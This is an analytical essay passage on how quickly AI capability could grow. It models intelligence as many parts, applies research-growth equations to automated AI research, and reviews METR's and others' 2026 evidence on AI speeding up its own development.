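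### Twenty parts

Another commenter asked Byrnes to suppose that the brain's method combines about 20 innovations. Evolution changes one thing at a time, so each innovation must have been useful by itself. Researchers who found some of them would then have a working but limited AI, and might need years to find the rest. The commenter allowed that one of the 20 could still account for most of the value. A third participant replied that researchers may find the parts in a different order than evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

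A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a complete mind needs many parts, each task uses 20 of them, and a task fails if any of its parts is missing. If a fraction f of the parts is in place, each independently of the others, the share of tasks that succeed is f²⁰. The last column of the table instead assumes that a third of tasks need three parts, a third need 20 and a third need 60.

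| Parts in place | Success if every task needs 20 parts | Success if tasks need 3, 20 or 60 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 17% |
| 90% | 12% | 28% |
| 95% | 36% | 42% |
| 99% | 82% | 78% |

If developers add 1 per cent of the parts every month, then after seven and a half years the system still fails at 88 per cent of tasks that need 20 parts, but ten months later it succeeds at all of them. If one project has 99 per cent of the parts and a rival nine months behind has 90 per cent, the leader can do nearly seven times as many of these tasks. So even if a mind consists of 100,000 separate parts, as Hanson believes, it could still become capable quite suddenly.

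Economists have found a similar pattern in models of invention. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes Martin Weitzman's model, in which each new idea combines two old ones. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 1,000 form almost 500,000. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues let components combine at random in twos, threes and larger groups, and also got a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion. Income per person has followed much the same pattern over the past two thousand years. But the explosion in income took generations and spread across many countries, so it supports Hanson's view that growth can speed up without one project taking the lead.

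The assumptions in the 20-part model probably make the jump steeper than it would be. Tasks vary in how many parts they need, so the last column would rise more gradually. Developers also start with the parts that most tasks use, rather than adding parts at random, so the ones still missing at 99 per cent may hardly matter. Missing parts may cluster as well. If a system lacks only the parts to do with chemistry, it fails at chemistry but can do the rest, and in the extreme case the share of successful tasks is f. The last parts may also be the hardest to find, which would stretch the final months into years.

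People can also do the parts of a task that a machine can't. Ngo gives this as a reason to expect the economic value of AI to rise fairly smoothly, since an animal has to do everything for itself but an AI can share a job with a person. A system that can do 90 per cent of the parts fails most 20-part tasks when it works alone, but a person can finish them by doing the remaining tenth. If every part takes the same time and handing work over takes none, a person helped by a machine that does a fraction f of the parts finishes 1/(1 − f) times as many tasks as before. That is 10 times as many at 90 per cent, 20 times at 95 and 100 times at 99, so even when people fill every gap, most of the gain comes from the last few parts.

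## How quickly could machines build up the structure they need?

Even if a mind needs a hundred thousand separate parts, machines might assemble them quickly by doing most of the research themselves. In 2002, when Yudkowsky still thought intelligence was complex, he expected AI to improve itself. On this view, the number of parts matters less than whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

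Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster computers, which let it do more thinking. If a 10 per cent improvement lets it find a further 12 per cent, and then 14.4, each gain is larger than the last. If 10 per cent leads only to 8, and then 6.4, the gains shrink and their total levels off at 50 per cent.

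Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know the returns. He asks each side to draw its own curve and state which historical facts would rule it out. He argues, partly from human evolution, that the returns to better brains can't have been falling steeply, because our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years with no sign that each further gain took much longer than the last. But culture was growing at the same time, and a cleverer ape gained more once there was more to learn from others. Selection for better brains may therefore have strengthened, which would hide falling returns.

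Hanson doubts that a single project could keep the returns for itself. In the posts that opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for making better tools, and plans to outgrow the world economy this way. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory had tried something similar in the 1960s. It developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext, partly to help its own staff invent more. Others adopted the ideas, and the whole computer industry benefited. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the human brains doing the inventing. An AI's tools could improve the AI itself, but Hanson still expects many firms to share the work and trade the results.

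### A model of research that speeds itself up

Economists have a standard model of how research drives progress, and Davidson and Houlden derive their forecasts from it in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Its main equation is

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β).

A is ability, R is research effort and c is a constant. Researchers usually let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, to avoid measuring intelligence. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice the effort produces only 1.5 times the progress. The exponent β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A takes 1.4 times as long as the one before.

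Now suppose AI does all the research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.07 times |
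| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |

With β at 0.5, the equation produces infinitely many doublings within 15 years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling in their model.

Progress can be very fast even when β is greater than λ. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.7, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. The pace of progress immediately rises about fourfold, because 10^0.6 is about 4, and then falls by about 7 per cent with each doubling. It returns to its original level after 20 doublings, which is a millionfold improvement. For people living through that period, it might matter little that returns were technically too low for an explosion.

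### Where complexity enters

Complexity can make β larger. If ability comes from many small parts and researchers find the most useful ones first, each doubling will take more parts than the last. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* similarly links high complexity to returns that fall as effort accumulates. In Michaud and colleagues' model of separate skills, halving a network's avoidable error takes twice as many skills if α is 1, but about 1,000 times as many if α is 0.1.

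Needing many skills slows research only if researchers have to supply them one at a time. A learning algorithm that picks them up from data removes that work, so β could be small even for a mind that holds an enormous amount of content. But if every skill needs its own training environment, researchers still have to work on each one separately. The length of the finished system therefore matters less than how much of it the algorithm can learn without help.

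Estimates of β from past technologies vary widely. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimated β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy as a whole. Even chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate only because companies devoted 18 times as much research effort to them as in the early 1970s. Some of the gap comes from the choice of units, since the number of transistors on a chip grows much faster than the value people get from them. But Hanson would also predict such a gap, because an economy contains many kinds of work and few inventions improve all of them.

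Some parts of a mind also describe facts about the world that nobody can work out by thinking alone. Someone has to run a drug trial, for example, or watch how a factory's machines wear out. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that R = (thinking)^0.5 × (experiments)^0.5, and AI can multiply only the thinking. R then grows only as the square root of A, which in effect cuts λ from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so the earlier explosion no longer occurs. The limit can be stricter if nobody can speed up the experiments. If a fifth of a project's time goes on waiting for them, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times faster.

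Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. As developers add more AI agents, more of the agents' work will be repeated or wasted, and advanced systems will become harder to improve as they grow more complex. In the growth model, wasted work means a low λ and growing complexity means a high β. The essay's conclusion depends on how strong these effects are.

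### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is above 1, progress by fully automated research speeds up. The two cases in the table have r values of 1.2 and 0.86.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 1.87 times as long as the last when r is 0.4, and 0.74 times as long when r is 3.6. Davidson and Houlden guess there is a 60 per cent chance that automated research would compress more than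 three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

The yearly gains behind these estimates are also uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. If much of the gain came from bigger computers, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, then research contributed less to it and r is lower than these estimates imply.

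Economists also disagree about how much experiments limit the feedback. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. Under one set of assumptions, researchers substitute for it easily. But if experiments must grow with the largest models, the estimates imply that companies need researchers and computing power in nearly fixed proportions, and extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. A short learning algorithm would not remove this limit if nobody could recognise a better version without a large test.

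### Progress on longer tasks

METR measures how well models manage longer work by their task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this one scale can cover very weak and very strong models because the tasks take human experts anything from seconds to many hours. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

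Succeeding half the time isn't enough for most jobs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. If its chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 93 minutes. So it must have failed many tasks that a person finishes quickly, which is another sign of uneven ability. A model with a longer horizon may still lack some of the skills that shorter tasks require.

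METR had few very long tasks, and it thought the upper end of its estimate for Opus 4.5, which was more than 20 hours, was probably noise. By May 2026 it considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Most of the tasks are also software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they leave out work in which people have to discover what the problem is or learn how a particular organisation operates. Hanson would expect much of the specific knowledge to be in that kind of work.

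To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. One change of method can evidently speed up progress on many tasks, as Yudkowsky would expect, without AI doing any of the research.

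### Is AI speeding up its own development?

By Anthropic's index, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. If that 26 per cent of the work took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come mainly from AI's help with work that people still lead.

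According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if research output is a product of several inputs and coding has an exponent of one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. Kwa has to assume that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as an older line, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

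Asking people how much AI helps them is less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, the median answers were that the tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates. They had reason to be cautious, because experienced programmers in a 2025 METR experiment believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The experiment used early 2025 models, so it is better evidence about people's judgement than about current tools.

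Most analysts who studied the feedback in mid-2026 thought it was still weak. Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists concluded in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it was "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by itself. In a summary published by METR (2026), two of them add that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses, causing a lot of confusion. Some people mean any help that AI gives to AI research, while others mean a process that needs no people.

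The technologist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the growth model, it could fall that far short even with favourable returns. Suppose that people still do most of the research, so doubling AI's ability raises total effort by only 10 per cent. R then grows as A^0.14. With λ at 0.6, the feedback is 0.6 × 0.14, or about 0.08. It has to exceed a β of 0.5, so it would need to be six times stronger. But a loop that is weak for this reason will strengthen as AI takes over more of the work, so a measurement from 2026 may not hold for long.

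In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of the company's progress. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, and published different conclusions on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main ones in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

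METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made important contributions alone. One said that people could now give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. If progress comes from many small improvements, as Hanson believes, this kind of help is especially useful, because making ideas easier to test speeds up the search for all of those improvements.

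If λ is 0.6, doubling the pace would take about 3.2 times as much research effort, because 3.2^0.6 is about 2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, the pace should have risen more than fourfold. Either they overestimate the help or much of it is wasted, for instance because there isn't enough computing power to test the extra ideas. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

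The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the test scores differently. Anthropic trained its Mythos model with far more computation than earlier ones, and a larger training run usually brings a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check. However, most of METR's alternative calculations gave a speed-up of about a factor of two.

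Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI contributes. METR (2026) had already criticised the company's February risk report for inadequately supporting its argument about automated research. METR now found that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since said in its filing for a stock-market listing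 that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, Rodriguez reports.

Research speeds up while AI is taking over more of it, even if r is below 1, so a doubled pace doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. What happens after AI has taken over that work depends on the returns. Rodriguez imagines two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months. If software efficiency normally triples every year, two years of progress is about 3.2 doublings. Ignoring hardware growth, λ would have to exceed β by about 0.32 for each such block to take half as long as the last. With λ at 0.6, r would be about 2.1, which is within Davidson and Houlden's range but well above their middle value.

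METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If competing companies all speed up together, progress could be very fast without the single runaway project that Hanson doubted.

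### What forecasters assume

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects the feedback to become very strong. In its 2025 forecast, an AI as good as the best human programmers makes research on algorithms five times as fast, and one as good as the best researchers makes it 25 times as fast. For the second stage to follow soon after the first, AI must quickly learn the remaining skills of a researcher, such as judging which experiments are worth running. This requires either that there are few such skills or that a learning method can acquire many of them at once. In *AI 2027*, research doesn't reach twice its normal speed until early 2027, so METR's estimate puts Anthropic a few months ahead of the scenario.

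Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu predicted that machines able to do all remote work were about 30 years away. They compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, they argued, but so did railways, banks, farming and new ways to organise work, and each made the others more useful. They expect AI to depend on equally broad progress in data, computing power and deployment. They still expect the economy eventually to double every year or two. Like Hanson, they think growth can be explosive without being concentrated in one laboratory.

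AI Futures and the founders of Mechanize disagree about how complex general intelligence is. If one learning method can acquire most skills from a modest amount of practice, a company can improve its AI mainly by doing research inside its own data centre. If each skill depends on separate data from the outside world, the company has to wait for the rest of the economy to supply it. They also disagree about how many experiments researchers need, which is a separate question because even a very simple algorithm could take thousands of large training runs to find.

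Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that change will take decades depends much less on complexity. They describe AI methods as a ladder on which each rung lets people get a computer to do a new task with less effort. They think nobody knows how many rungs remain, so their view allows for a short general method. They expect slow change mainly because organisations need time to adapt, and a one-page theory of intelligence would not shorten a hospital's safety trial. Evidence that laboratories are improving their models faster therefore counts against the forecast only if those improvements also lead people to use AI faster.

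The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and experienced forecasters in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the forecasters. These dates are later than those in *AI 2027*, partly because the survey's definition is demanding. It requires AI to outperform nine-tenths of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a single occupation that depends on scarce data could delay the date until years after AI had automated its own research. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute also thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

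METR's November findings have changed some forecasts. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and considers the findings a big reason to expect superintelligence within one or two years. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build it within the next year. Both were surprised by how much AI was already speeding up the research, so neither needed to decide whether intelligence has a short description.
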